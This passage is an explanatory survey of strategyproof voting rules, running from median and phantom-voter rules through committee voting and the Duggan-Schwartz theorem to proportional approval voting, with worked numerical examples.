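Weymark credits the economist Duncan Black with showing that, for an odd number of voters, the median favourite also wins every head-to-head majority vote. The middle voter and everyone with an earlier favourite prefer the median favourite to any later time, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to any earlier time.

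### Moulin's fixed votes

The economist Hervé Moulin found in 1980 that the median rule belongs to a larger family of rules. In these rules, the designer adds fixed votes, often called phantom voters, before the election, and the median of the fixed and real votes wins. With five voters and four fixed votes, the winner is the fifth of the nine votes along the line.

| Fixed votes | Winner in the example | What the rule does |
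|---|---|---|
| Two at 18:00, two at 21:00 | 19:30 | Elects the median favourite |
| Four at 18:00 | 18:00 | Elects the earliest favourite |
| Three at 18:00, one at 21:00 | 18:30 | Elects the second-earliest favourite |
| Four at 21:00 | 21:00 | Elects the latest favourite |
| Four at 19:00 | 19:00 | Elects 19:00 unless all favourites are earlier or all are later |

The last rule would suit a group that usually eats at 19:00 and wants to change the time only if everyone wants to eat earlier or everyone wants to eat later.

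All these rules are strategyproof for the same reason. Suppose one voter's eight colleagues have voted, and let l and h be the fourth and fifth of their votes in order. If the voter names a time between l and h, that time wins. If they name an earlier time, l wins, and if they name a later one, h wins. The voter can therefore elect any time from l to h, but no other, and an honest vote elects the one they like best.

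Moulin proved that, with n voters and single-peaked preferences, the rules with n − 1 fixed votes are the only anonymous, Pareto-efficient and strategyproof rules. If the rule need not be efficient, it may have n + 1 fixed votes. With five voters, for instance, six fixed votes at 19:00 always elect 19:00 because they outnumber the voters. If the rule may also treat voters differently, the general formula needs one fixed alternative for every group of voters, including the empty group, which makes 32 for five voters.

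Weymark shows that every strategyproof and efficient rule on this domain depends only on the voters' favourites, so asking for full rankings would not give the designer any additional rules of this kind. Information beyond the favourites can matter if some times in the middle can never win. For example, a majority vote between 18:00 and 21:00 is strategyproof, but a voter whose favourite is 19:30 has to say which of the two they prefer. This rule is inefficient because it rejects 19:30 even if everyone likes it best.

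### Why ranges are harder

Now suppose the voters report ranges instead of single times.

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 18:00 | 18:30–19:00 | 19:30–20:00 | 20:30–21:00 | 21:00 |

A voter's preference is weakly single-peaked if they have an ideal alternative and each step away from it leads to something they like no better than the last. Because the voter may be indifferent between neighbouring alternatives, they can have several favourites, which always form an unbroken range. Such a voter may have only two levels of preference, or may like alternatives less the further they are from the favourites.

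Ties in a voter's preferences cause problems because strategyproofness places few limits on how a rule responds to a voter who likes the winner. With single-peaked preferences and single-choice ballots, a voter can change the winner only by moving their reported favourite across the winner or away from it. But a voter who likes several alternatives equally doesn't care which of them wins, so a strategyproof rule may choose among them in odd ways.

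For example, one rule replaces each range with its first time if the range contains an even number of times, and with its last time otherwise, then elects the median. This rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof, because it represents each voter by one of their own favourites. With the ballots above, it elects 19:30. If voter 3 also accepts 20:30, their range contains three times, so the rule represents them by 20:30, which wins. Voter 3 likes both times equally, but the other four voters do not.

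Berga and Moreno's *Strategic Requirements with Indifference* compares the two domains using non-bossiness, a condition that roughly prevents voters from changing the outcome for others without changing how good it is for themselves. With single-peaked preferences, the strategyproof rules that satisfy this condition are exactly those in Moulin's general family. When voters can have several favourites, the only strategyproof rules that satisfy it are those that ignore the ballots.

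Lederer recounts that Dolors Berga had already described the strategyproof rules for ranges in 1998. Each such rule first picks one alternative from each voter's range and then applies a rule from Moulin's general family to those picks. The pick from a voter's range may depend on everyone's ballots, as long as the other voters can't profit from influencing it. This description doesn't give a simple formula, and Lederer observes that nobody has found an appealing one.

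### Robustness

Lederer avoids the difficulty by requiring more than strategyproofness. Suppose a voter removes the first or last alternative from their range. A rule is robust if the winner then stays the same or moves from the removed alternative to the one next to it in the range. Adding an alternative at either end has the reverse effect. The rule based on even and odd numbers is not robust, because the winner moved from 19:30 to 20:30, skipping 20:00.

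Robustness implies strategyproofness if each voter's honest range is their set of favourites. A voter who likes the winner has nothing to gain. If the winner is 19:30 and a voter likes only 20:30 and 21:00, they could gain only by moving the winner to a later time.

The voter can reach any false range by changing one end at a time. If the false range also lies entirely after 19:30, none of these changes involves the winner, so it stays the same. Otherwise, the voter first extends the range towards earlier times. Adding 20:00 and 19:30 has no effect. Adding 19:00 can move the winner from 19:30 to 19:00, which is no better for the voter, and adding even earlier times can only move it earlier. The voter then adjusts the later end. Removing times there can only move the winner earlier, and adding times has no effect because the winner is not at that end. So no false range produces a later winner.

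### Position-threshold rules

Lederer describes a family of robust rules that extends Moulin's. For each time x, every voter receives a position:

- 0 if their whole range is later than x;
- 1 if their range ends at x or earlier;
- a weight between 0 and 1, which the designer sets for x, if x is in their range but is not its last member.

The rule averages these positions and elects the first time whose average reaches its threshold. Thresholds may differ between times but must not rise along the line. The designer must also choose the weights so that once one time reaches its threshold, all later times do too. Weights that never fall along the line satisfy this condition.

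Here are the sums of the five voters' positions for three choices of weight. With a threshold of one half, a time needs a sum of at least 2.5.

| Time | Weight 1 | Weight ½ | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18:30 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 19:00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 19:30 | **3** | **2.5** | 2 |
| 20:00 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| 20:30 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 21:00 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With weight 1, the rule elects the median of the ranges' start times, and with weight 0, the median of their end times. With weight ½, each voter in effect casts half a vote for each end of their range.

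Lederer proves that these are the only robust, anonymous and unanimous rules that meet two conditions on combining electorates. The first, reinforcement, is the single-winner version of the consistency condition that Brandl and Peters use for approval voting. The second, right-biased continuity, requires roughly that enough copies of one electorate outweigh another, with an allowance for ties.

Robustness can't be weakened to strategyproofness here, because rules such as the one based on even and odd numbers would then qualify. Reinforcement is also necessary. Lederer's example is a rule that rounds up the base-2 logarithm of the number of voters, then uses the starts of the ranges if the result is odd and the ends if it is even. It would use the starts for five voters and the ends for nine.

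Some position-threshold rules elect a time that nobody reported. For example, if every voter wants either 18:00 or 21:00, a fixed vote at 19:00 can make 19:00 win. If the winner must be on at least one ballot, all the thresholds that affect the result must be equal, and the weights must never decrease along the line.

### The endpoint-median rule and approval voting

The rule with all weights and thresholds equal to one half is the endpoint-median rule. It lists the two ends of each voter's range in order, entering a time twice if the voter approves only that time, and elects the earlier of the two middle entries. For the five voters, the list is 18:00, 18:00, 18:30, 19:00, 19:30, 20:00, 20:30, 21:00, 21:00, 21:00, so the fifth entry, 19:30, wins.

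Lederer shows that the endpoint-median rule is the only position-threshold rule that satisfies strong unanimity and elects a time whenever more than half of the voters report only that time. The second property forces the thresholds to be one half, and strong unanimity forces the weights to be one half. Suppose two voters report 19:00–19:30 and one reports only 19:30. The median of the starts is 19:00, although 19:30 is the only time all three like. If the third voter reports only 19:00 instead, the median of the ends is 19:30, even though all three now like only 19:00 in common. The endpoint-median rule elects the shared time in both cases.

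On the five original ballots, approval voting instead elects 21:00, which has two approvals, while each of the other times has one. Which winner is better depends on what voters think of the times outside their ranges.

| Voters' preferences | 19:30 against 21:00 | Is approval voting truthful? | Is the endpoint-median rule truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 21:00 wins by two votes to one | Yes | Yes |
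| Several favourites, and times get worse with distance from them | 19:30 wins by three votes to two | No | Yes |

In the second case, voters 1 and 2 like neither time but prefer 19:30, which is closer. Voter 2 can then manipulate approval voting by reporting 18:30–19:30, which creates a tie between 19:30 and 21:00. If ties go to the earliest time, 19:30 wins.

The endpoint-median rule is truthful on the larger domain but can be inefficient when voters have two levels of preference. Suppose voter 3 reports 19:30–21:00. The rule still elects 19:30, which only voter 3 likes. Voters 4 and 5 prefer 21:00, and the other three voters are indifferent between the two times. Approval voting elects 21:00. Approval voting is therefore the better choice when the designer knows that voters have two levels of preference, but the endpoint-median rule is safer if distance may matter.

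The endpoint-median rule loses its guarantee if the ballot asks for all acceptable times instead of favourites. If voter 3's only favourite is 20:00 but they accept any time from 19:30 to 20:00, reporting that whole range makes 19:30 win, whereas reporting 20:00 alone would make 20:00 win.

In a related problem, the outcome is a range, such as the start and end of an event. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) proves that, for single-peaked preferences over ranges, taking the median start and the median end is the only efficient, anonymous and strategyproof rule when the number of voters is odd, and that no such rule exists when it is even.

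### Agents who control several locations

The set an agent reports can also describe what the agent owns. Suppose firms that each own several shops along a road are choosing the site of a shared depot, and each firm wants to minimize the total distance from the depot to its own shops. A firm with three shops likes the location of its middle shop best, and likes other sites less the further they are from it in either direction.

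The median of all the shops minimises the total distance to them, but the rule that elects it is not strategyproof. Let firm A have shops at 0, 3 and 10, firm B at 2, 6 and 7, and firm C at 5, 8 and 9. The median of the nine locations is 6, which gives A a total distance of 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. If A reports that its shop at 10 is at 0, the median becomes 5, and its total distance falls to 5 + 2 + 5 = 12.

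A better rule takes each firm's median first and then the median of those medians. For A, B and C, this is the median of 3, 6 and 8, which is again 6, and A's lie no longer helps. In *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, Yan and Chen (2020) show that if all n agents control the same odd number of locations, every anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rule uses only each agent's median location and chooses the median of those n locations and n − 1 fixed votes.

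The proof begins by fixing one agent's median and everyone else's reports. Two outcomes on the same side of that median are then impossible, since the agent would change the other locations in their report to get the nearer one. So at most two outcomes remain, one on each side, and the agent's report may decide between them.

Some strategyproof rules use the extra detail in this way. One rule elects the median of the agents' medians unless it falls between two chosen points, say 4 and 7. In that case, the rule holds a majority vote between 4 and 7, with each agent voting for the point with the smaller total distance. But if every agent's median is 5, the rule elects 4 or 7 although everyone prefers 5. Yan and Chen prove that efficiency excludes all such cases.

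Using only each firm's median can increase the total distance from the shops to the depot. Suppose two firms each have two shops at 0 and one at 10, and a third has all three at 10. The firms' medians are 0, 0 and 10, so the depot goes to 0, and the total distance is 50, whereas it would be 40 with the depot at 10.

Yan and Chen derive the same family of rules for agents who can also hide locations or report some of them more than once. Agents with an even number of locations need more care, because they may have a range of best sites. Suppose one agent controls 0 and 10, another controls 4, and the fixed vote is at the far left. If the rule represents the first agent by 0, it elects 0, even though 4 would be just as good for the first agent and better for the second.

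The ballot must also show which locations belong to the same agent. Yan and Chen prove that without this information, only a rule that ignores the reports is strategyproof.

### Mechanisms that rely on strategic ballots

Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, instead use sets to produce the right winner in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only their own. Their voters have single-peaked preferences and strategically choose which ranges to report.

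In their simplest mechanism, the alternatives are the points from 0 to 1. Each voter reports a range and gives one approval to every point in it. The winner is the point with half of all approvals on each side. Suppose three voters have favourites 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In the only equilibrium, the first two report everything from 0 to ⅓ and the third reports everything from ⅓ to 1. The winner is ⅓, which has ⅔ units of approval on each side.

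The first voter would like the winner to be further left, but every other range moves it to the right:

| First voter reports | Approval to the left of ⅓ | Approval to the right of ⅓ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.375 |

The shorter range leaves out approvals to the left of the winner, and the longer one adds approvals to the right. In general, a voter whose favourite is to the left of the winner should approve everything up to the winner and nothing beyond it, so the best ballot depends on how the others vote. If both other voters reported ⅔ to 1, this voter's best range would be 0 to ⅔.

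No ballot is always best, but the equilibrium winner is the alternative that a rule from Moulin's family would elect if everyone were honest. In the example, it is the median of the three favourites and two fixed votes at ⅓ and ⅔. Núñez and Xefteris can reproduce every rule with n − 1 fixed votes in this way by changing the weight given to each range, provided that no two fixed votes strictly between 0 and 1 are at the same point.

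This includes the ordinary median rule. In an example with three voters, each ballot has a weight of one plus the length of the reported range, spread evenly over that range. The winner in equilibrium is 0.2, the median of the voters' favourites. The first voter reports 0 to 0.2, the third reports 0.2 to 1, and the second can keep the winner at 0.2 by reporting 0 to about 0.27.

Such a mechanism is preferable to the median rule because the median rule has many other equilibria. If all three voters name 0.9, no one can change the result alone, although two of them would rather have 0.2. The approval mechanism has only one equilibrium winner. Núñez and Xefteris also point to experiments in which many participants did not tell the truth under strategyproof procedures.

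But the approval mechanism requires voters to predict the winner correctly. If the first voter in the simplest version expects 0.5 to win and approves everything up to that point, the winner moves from ⅓ to 0.375, further from their favourite, 0.1. Under the median rule, they could name their favourite without predicting anything.

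## Choosing a set of any size

A club choosing new members can admit all the candidates, some of them or none. With three candidates, there are eight possible outcomes, and voters have to compare whole sets. Strategyproof rules exist for such decisions if a voter's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on who else gets in.

Each voter's ballot names their ideal set of new members. The ballot {a, b} means that the voter wants both a and b to join and c to stay out, whereas on an approval ballot in a single-winner election it would mean that the voter would be equally happy with a or b.

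### Separable preferences

A voter's preference over sets is separable if adding a candidate they consider good improves every set and adding one they consider bad makes every set worse. The voter's ideal set then contains exactly the good candidates. A voter who likes a and b individually but doesn't want both, perhaps because the two quarrel, doesn't have a separable preference.

The simplest separable preferences are additive. The voter gives each candidate a positive or negative value and compares sets by their totals. If a is worth 4, b is worth −2 and c is worth −1, the ranking from best to worst is

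{a}, {a, c}, {a, b}, {a, b, c}, nobody, {c}, {b}, {b, c}.

With three or more candidates, some separable preferences are not additive. Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, give the example of a voter who likes all three candidates and prefers a to b, but prefers {b, c} to {a, c}, perhaps because b and c work well together. No fixed values for the candidates can produce this ranking, because adding c's value to both a's and b's doesn't change which is larger.

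### Voting by committees

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, identified all the strategyproof rules that can elect any subset of the candidates when preferences are separable. These rules decide on each candidate separately, using a list of winning coalitions, which are groups of voters whose support is enough to admit that candidate. The lists may differ between candidates, but a winning coalition must remain winning when more voters join it. For example, the club might admit a with any two votes, but b only with the votes of voter 1 and at least one other. The "committees" in the name are these groups of voters, not the people they elect.

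Honest voting is optimal because a vote for a can change only whether a is chosen. By separability, the voter prefers the outcome with a exactly when they consider a good, whether or not b and c are chosen.

A strategyproof rule that uses only ideal sets must have this form. With the other ballots fixed, let S and T be two possible ballots for voter 1 that both include a. Suppose a joins if voter 1 casts S, but not if voter 1 casts T. If voter 1's ideal set is T, and a matters more to them than all the other candidates together, they would do better by casting S, which violates strategyproofness. So S and T must have the same effect on a. The same is true of two ballots that both leave a out, because voter 1 might care most about keeping a out.

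Whether a is chosen therefore depends only on who votes for a. An extra vote for a also can't keep it out, since a voter who cares mostly about a would then withhold that vote. So the groups whose votes admit a are the winning coalitions. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou's theorem also covers rules under which voters rank all the sets, and such rules can't use the extra information.

### Quotas

If the rule is anonymous, whether a candidate is chosen depends only on how many votes they get. Since extra votes never hurt a candidate, each candidate has a quota and is chosen if they get at least that many votes. With five voters, each quota is a number from 1 to 5, so there are 5³ = 125 anonymous rules for three candidates. Only five of these are also neutral, because neutrality requires the same quota for every candidate.

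Suppose the five voters cast these ballots.

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal set | a, b | a, c | a | b | a, b, c |

Candidate a has four votes, b has three and c has two.

| Quota for a | Quota for b | Quota for c | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | a, b, c |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | a, b |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | a |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | nobody |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | b, c |

Suppose voter 3 has the values 4, −2 and −1 from the earlier example. With a quota of 3 for every alternative, the outcome {a, b} is worth 2 to this voter, who would prefer a alone. But a and b each have three votes without voter 3, so both are chosen however voter 3 votes. Voter 3 can change the outcome only by approving c, which would add c and lower the value to 1.

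Deciding on each candidate separately can give a result that nobody likes. Suppose the ballots are {a}, {a}, {b}, {b} and {c}, and the quota is 3. No candidate reaches the quota, so none is admitted. If each voter values their own candidate at 4 and each of the other two at −1, admitting all three would be worth 2 to everyone.

Other quotas don't solve this problem. Whatever the quota, two of the five voters can lose on a candidate, either by supporting one who fails (if the quota is 3 or more) or by opposing one who succeeds (if it is 3 or less). With three candidates, we can therefore choose the ballots so that each voter loses on one candidate. If each voter cares more about that candidate than about the other two together, all five would prefer the opposite outcome, which admits exactly the candidates that the rule rejects. The same argument works for any group of two or more voters,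 so with three or more candidates, no anonymous and strategyproof rule that can choose every subset is Pareto-efficient.

### When some sets are impossible

Now suppose the club has exactly two places for the three candidates. It admits the two with the most votes and breaks ties alphabetically. Two voters have voted for a and c, and two for b and c. Voter 5 values b at 10, a at 6 and c at 0.

| Voter 5 votes for | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Admitted | Value to voter 5 |
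|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, the best possible pair | 3 | 3 | 4 | a, c | 6 |
| b and c | 2 | 3 | 5 | b, c | 10 |

Voter 5 considers *a* good but should not vote for *a*. If *a* gets a place here, another alternative loses it, so the voter has to compare *a* with the alternative that would otherwise get in. Under a quota rule, a vote for *a* affects only whether *a* is chosen.

A rule with quotas can fail to be strategyproof for the same reason. In an example from Barberà, Massó and Neme, three voters can admit at most one of two candidates, x and y, and admission requires all three votes. Voter 1 likes both candidates but prefers x, while the other two voters vote for y. Nobody gets in if voter 1 votes for x, so voter 1 does better by voting for y, who is then admitted.

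The three economists show that, for any collection of possible sets, the candidates can be divided in exactly one way into smallest blocks such that every choice allowed in one block is compatible with every choice allowed in the others. If preferences are additive and the rule can select every possible set, the number of choices allowed in a block determines which rules are strategyproof.

| Options in the block | Example | How a strategyproof rule decides |
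|---|---|---|
| One candidate, in or out | t or nobody | By winning coalitions, as before |
| Two other options | r alone, or s and q together | By a vote between the two options |
| Three or more | x, y or neither | One voter decides |

Different voters may control different blocks. But when exactly two of three candidates must be elected, there is only one block, and its options are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. One voter must then choose both members. One voter must likewise choose the whole committee for any fixed size if there are at least three candidates and not all can be elected. When the size is one, this is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Truthful rules for committees of fixed size therefore require voters to have simpler preferences, such as dichotomous ones.

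Even fewer rules are strategyproof if voters may have any separable preference. Suppose a town can build a stadium only if it also builds a road, and is deciding separately on a train line. Voter 1 alone decides on the road and the stadium, while the train line needs the votes of both voter 1 and voter 2. Voter 1 dislikes the road but likes the other two projects. If the train line is built, voter 1 would accept the road to get the stadium, but if it isn't, they would rather have neither the road nor the stadium.

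Voter 1 most wants all three projects. If they vote for all three and voter 2 votes against the train line, the town builds only the road and the stadium, and voter 1 would have done better by voting for none. This can't happen with an additive preference, because the train line never changes how the voter compares the other options. Barberà, Massó and Neme prove that with separable preferences and at least three possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule is dictatorial unless every candidate whose outcome isn't certain can be elected or rejected independently of the others.

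### Sets as ballots and sets as outcomes

Whether voters report sets is a separate question from whether the outcome is a set. When the outcome is a set, it also matters whether the group gets every alternative in it or only one.

| Ballot | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | One alternative | The elections covered by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem |
| Set | One alternative | Approval voting with a fixed tie-breaking order |
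| Set | A set whose members all get in | The club |
| Ranking | A set from which one alternative later wins | A shortlist, or a tie that someone else resolves |

The theorem about winning coalitions applies to the club, where a voter who likes a and b would rather have both than only one. It doesn't apply to a shortlist, because a voter who likes a better than b has no reason to want b on the list with a, however much they like b.

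### The Duggan-Schwartz theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that there is always a single winner. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, asked whether a reasonable rule could avoid manipulation by allowing occasional ties. Adding a tie-breaking rule and applying the older theorem doesn't fully answer the question, because voters often can't predict how a tie will be broken. For example, the House of Representatives settled the undecided presidential election of 1824, and its choice surprised some voters more than others.

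Their theorem therefore uses a strict test of what counts as a gain. Suppose a misreport changes the set of winners from X to Y. The voter may attach any positive probabilities to the members of each set. The change counts as a gain only if, for every choice of these probabilities, some values that fit the voter's ranking make Y better on average. This is the case in two situations:

- Y contains an alternative better than everything in X. An optimist would then prefer Y.
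- X contains an alternative worse than everything in Y. A pessimist would then prefer Y.

For the optimist, if the best alternative in Y is valuable enough, even a small chance of getting it outweighs everything else. For the pessimist, if the worst alternative in X is bad enough, avoiding even a small chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem states that if voters have strict rankings of at least three alternatives, no rule meets all of these conditions:

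- No voter can ever gain in this sense by misreporting.
- Every alternative is among the winners for some combination of rankings.
- There is no voter whose favourite always wins alone.
- There is a single winner whenever all voters but one have the same ranking, with x first and y second, and the remaining voter either agrees with them or only swaps x and y.

The last condition excludes rules that avoid manipulation by returning too many winners. One such rule always returns every alternative, and another always returns the favourites of voters 1 and 2. Both meet the other three conditions. The last condition is weak in a large electorate, where it only prevents one dissenter from forcing a tie against everyone else. It is much stronger with two voters, because the dissenter is then half the electorate.

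### How the result depends on comparing sets

One rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the alternatives otherwise. With three voters and three alternatives, it meets every condition of the theorem except the one on gains.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | a, b, c |
| Voter 1 lies | b, a, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | b |

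When everyone votes honestly, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no Condorcet winner. Voter 1 can make b the only winner by moving b to the top. Whether voter 1 gains from this depends on how they compare the two winning sets.

| How voter 1 judges a set | Is {b} better than {a, b, c}? |
|---|---|
| By its best member | No, because a is better than b |
| By its worst member | Yes, because b is better than c |
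| By its average, with equal chances | Only if b's value is more than halfway from c's to a's |
| By Kelly's test | No |

The economist Jerry Kelly introduced a very cautious test in 1977. Under Kelly's test, a voter prefers Y to X only if every member of Y is at least as good as every member of X, and some member of Y is better than some member of X. Duggan and Schwartz note that the impossibility disappears in this example if a gain has to hold for one fixed set of values whatever the probabilities are. Voter 1's lie does not meet this requirement because a might have been almost certain to win from {a, b, c}.

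Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer report in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* that several rules are strategyproof under Kelly's test when rankings are strict. One is the top cycle, which returns the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it. In the example, the top cycle returns the same winners as the rule above.

Most of these results fail if voters may report ties as well as strict rankings, because this enlarges the domain. The Pareto rule, which returns all the Pareto-efficient alternatives, remains strategyproof, but it often returns many winners. Brandt and colleagues show that this indecisiveness is hard to avoid. If each alternative can win alone under some combination of preferences, a strategyproof rule must sometimes include among the winners an alternative that loses every head-to-head vote. An efficient and strategyproof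 rule that uses only the number of voters who prefer x to y for each pair must return at least one of each voter's favourites.

### Sets at the two ends of a line

If voters can have only certain kinds of preferences, a set-valued rule can be strategyproof without returning more winners than necessary. Suppose a region is choosing a landfill site along a road. Each voter has a least preferred site and likes other sites more the further they are from it in either direction. These preferences are called single-dipped, and every voter's favourite site is one of the two ends of the road.

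Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, require every chosen site to be some voter's favourite, so the outcome is the west end, the east end or both. A voter who prefers the west end ranks these outcomes in the order {west}, {west, east}, {east}, and a voter who prefers the east end ranks them in reverse. The strategyproof rules again give each end its own winning coalitions, but now at least one end must always win.

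For anonymous rules, this means one quota for each end. With n voters, the two quotas can add up to at most n + 1, since otherwise both ends could fall short of their quotas. With five voters, for example, both quotas could be 2.

| Voters who prefer the east end | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | West | Both | East |

If both quotas are 3, exactly one end always wins, by majority.

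In the club, a block with the three options {x}, {y} and {x, y} would require a dictator. The landfill rules avoid this because nobody can like {west, east} best, which leaves only two possible rankings of the three outcomes. This assumption is reasonable if the set is a shortlist, but if the region built a landfill at both ends, many voters would presumably prefer one landfill at the wrong end to two.

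Pareto-efficiency does not exclude the sites in between. Suppose there are four sites in a row, and one voter prefers sites further west while the other prefers sites further east. The second site is neither voter's favourite, but choosing any other site instead would make one of them worse off.

### Drawing a set at random

A rule can also choose the shortlist by lottery. In Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, voters judge a shortlist by the average value of its members, weighted by each member's chance of being the final winner. For every shortlist X, lying must never raise a voter's chance of getting a shortlist at least as good as X. If all voters have the same favourite, that alternative must be the only one on the shortlist.

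Which rules qualify depends on what voters believe about the final stage. If each voter may have their own beliefs, only random dictatorships qualify. These rules choose one voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and return only that voter's favourite, so the shortlist always contains exactly one alternative.

If all voters consider the members of a shortlist equally likely to win, the rule can instead draw a pair of voters and return both their favourites. Suppose it draws voters 1 and 2. Voter 1 values a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0, and voter 2's favourite is c.

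| Voter 1 names | Shortlist | Value with equal chances | Value if b's chance has four times the weight of a's or c's |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, c | 5 | 5 |
| b | b, c | 4.5 | 7.2 |

If the chances are equal, voter 1 does best by naming a, but a voter who believes b is much more likely than a to beat c in the final stage should name b.

Returning the favourites of three voters is not strategyproof, even when each alternative on the shortlist has an equal chance of being chosen. Suppose a third voter also names a. If voter 1 is honest, the shortlist is still {a, c}, which is worth 5 to voter 1. If voter 1 names b instead, the third voter's ballot keeps a on the shortlist, so voter 1 gets {a, b, c}, which is worth about 6.3.

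Karmokar and colleagues use three voters to illustrate the lottery over pairs. A pair may be the same voter twice, and then the shortlist contains only that voter's favourite.

| Pair | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

If voters 1 and 2 like a best and voter 3 likes b best, the shortlist is {a} with probability 0.5, {b} with probability 0.1 and {a, b} with probability 0.4.

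With equal chances, these lotteries are the only unanimous and strategyproof rules, except that some others also qualify when there are exactly three alternatives and at least four voters. One of these other rules treats four voters alike. When two of them favour a, one favours b and one favours c, it returns {b} with probability 0.09, {b, c} with 0.09 and {a, b} with 0.23. To match the first two probabilities, a lottery over pairs that treated voters alike would have to give each single voter and each pair a probability of 0.09. Two pairs produce {a, b}, so its probability would then be 0.18, not 0.23.

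## Electing a committee of fixed size

Many groups fill a fixed number of seats, such as five places on a board. If voters may have any additive preference over committees, a strategyproof rule must let one voter choose the whole board, as the previous section showed. It doesn't have to if voters have dichotomous preferences over the candidates and only want as many liked candidates as possible to win seats. But the rules that are strategyproof for such voters don't guarantee seats to large minorities. In this section, n voters elect k of m candidates, and each voter casts an approval ballot.

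### The k most approved candidates

The simplest rule gives the seats to the k candidates with the most approvals and breaks ties by a fixed order. It is strategyproof for voters who judge a committee by how many of its members they like. The step-by-step proof for a single winner carries over. Adding a disliked candidate to the ballot can only give that candidate someone else's seat, and dropping a liked one can only make that candidate lose a seat. Neither change can increase the number of members the voter likes.

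In the earlier example of the club with two places, voter 5 gained by omitting a from their ballot, but only because they preferred b to a. A voter who liked both equally would have gained nothing, since one member they liked would have been elected either way.

*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) shows the weakness of this rule with an example of nine voters and three seats. Five voters approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. Candidates a, b and c get five approvals each and take all the seats, so 44 percent of the voters have no representative.

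### Three ways to define a gain

An approval ballot shows which candidates a voter likes, but not how the voter compares committees. Peters considers three tests of whether a misreport has helped the voter.

| Test | The voter gains if the new committee |
|---|---|
| Count | contains more candidates the voter likes |
| Hamming distance | disagrees with the honest ballot about fewer candidates |
| Superset | keeps every liked member of the old committee and adds at least one |

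The Hamming distance counts liked candidates without a seat and disliked candidates with one. If a voter likes p candidates and s of them are on the committee of size k, the distance is (p − s) + (k − s) = p + k − 2s. Since p and k are fixed, the distance falls exactly when s rises, so the first two tests are equivalent. They can differ when the number of winners varies, as in the club that could admit any number of members.

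The superset test is stricter about what counts as a gain. A voter who approves a, b and c might like a so much that they prefer a committee whose only approved member is a to one that includes b and c but not a. The count test would treat the change from {a} to {b, c} as a gain, but the superset test would not. Every gain under the superset test is also a gain under the count test, so it is easier for a rule to be strategyproof under the superset test, and an impossibility result that uses it is stronger.

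### Justified representation and Proportional Approval Voting

Splitting n voters into k equal groups, one per seat, puts n/k voters in each group. Aziz and colleagues used this number to define *justified representation*, which requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a member of the committee. In the example with nine voters and three seats, n/k is 3, so at least one of the four supporters of d must approve a committee member.

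This condition requires only one representative, however large the group. Under *extended justified representation*, if a group of at least ℓ · n/k voters all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates, at least one voter in the group must approve at least ℓ members of the committee.

Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which T. N. Thiele proposed in 1895, satisfies both conditions. A voter gives a committee 1 point if they approve one of its members, 1 + ½ points if they approve two, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ points if they approve three. The committee with the most points wins. In the example, {a, b, c} has 5 × 11/6 ≈ 9.2 points, while {a, b, d} has 5 × 1.5 + 4 = 11.5, so d gets a seat.

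PAV is one of the Thiele rules, which differ in how many points a committee gets for each additional member a voter approves. If every approved member adds 1 point, the k most approved candidates win. If only the first adds a point, the result is the Chamberlin-Courant rule, which maximises the number of voters who approve at least one member.

*Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) gives an example with ten voters and five seats that separates these rules. Six voters approve e, f, g, h and i. The other four ballots are {a, c}, {b, c}, {d} and {d}.

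| Rule | Points per approved member | Committee | Seats for the majority's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approved | 1, 1, 1, … | e, f, g, h, i | 5 |
| PAV | 1, ½, ⅓, … | c, d, e, f, g | 3 |
| Chamberlin-Courant | 1, 0, 0, … | a, b, c, d, e | 1 |

Only PAV gives 60 percent of the voters 60 percent of the seats.

### Dropping popular candidates

PAV is proportional because each additional winner a voter approves adds fewer points, but this also makes the rule manipulable. A voter whose favourites already have seats has less influence on the remaining ones, so voters can benefit from hiding their support for candidates who will win anyway. Peters gives an example with three seats, in which three voters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {a, b, d}. PAV elects {a, b, c} if everyone votes truthfully. If one of the last two voters reports only {d}, PAV elects {a, b, d}, and that voter approves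 of all three winners.

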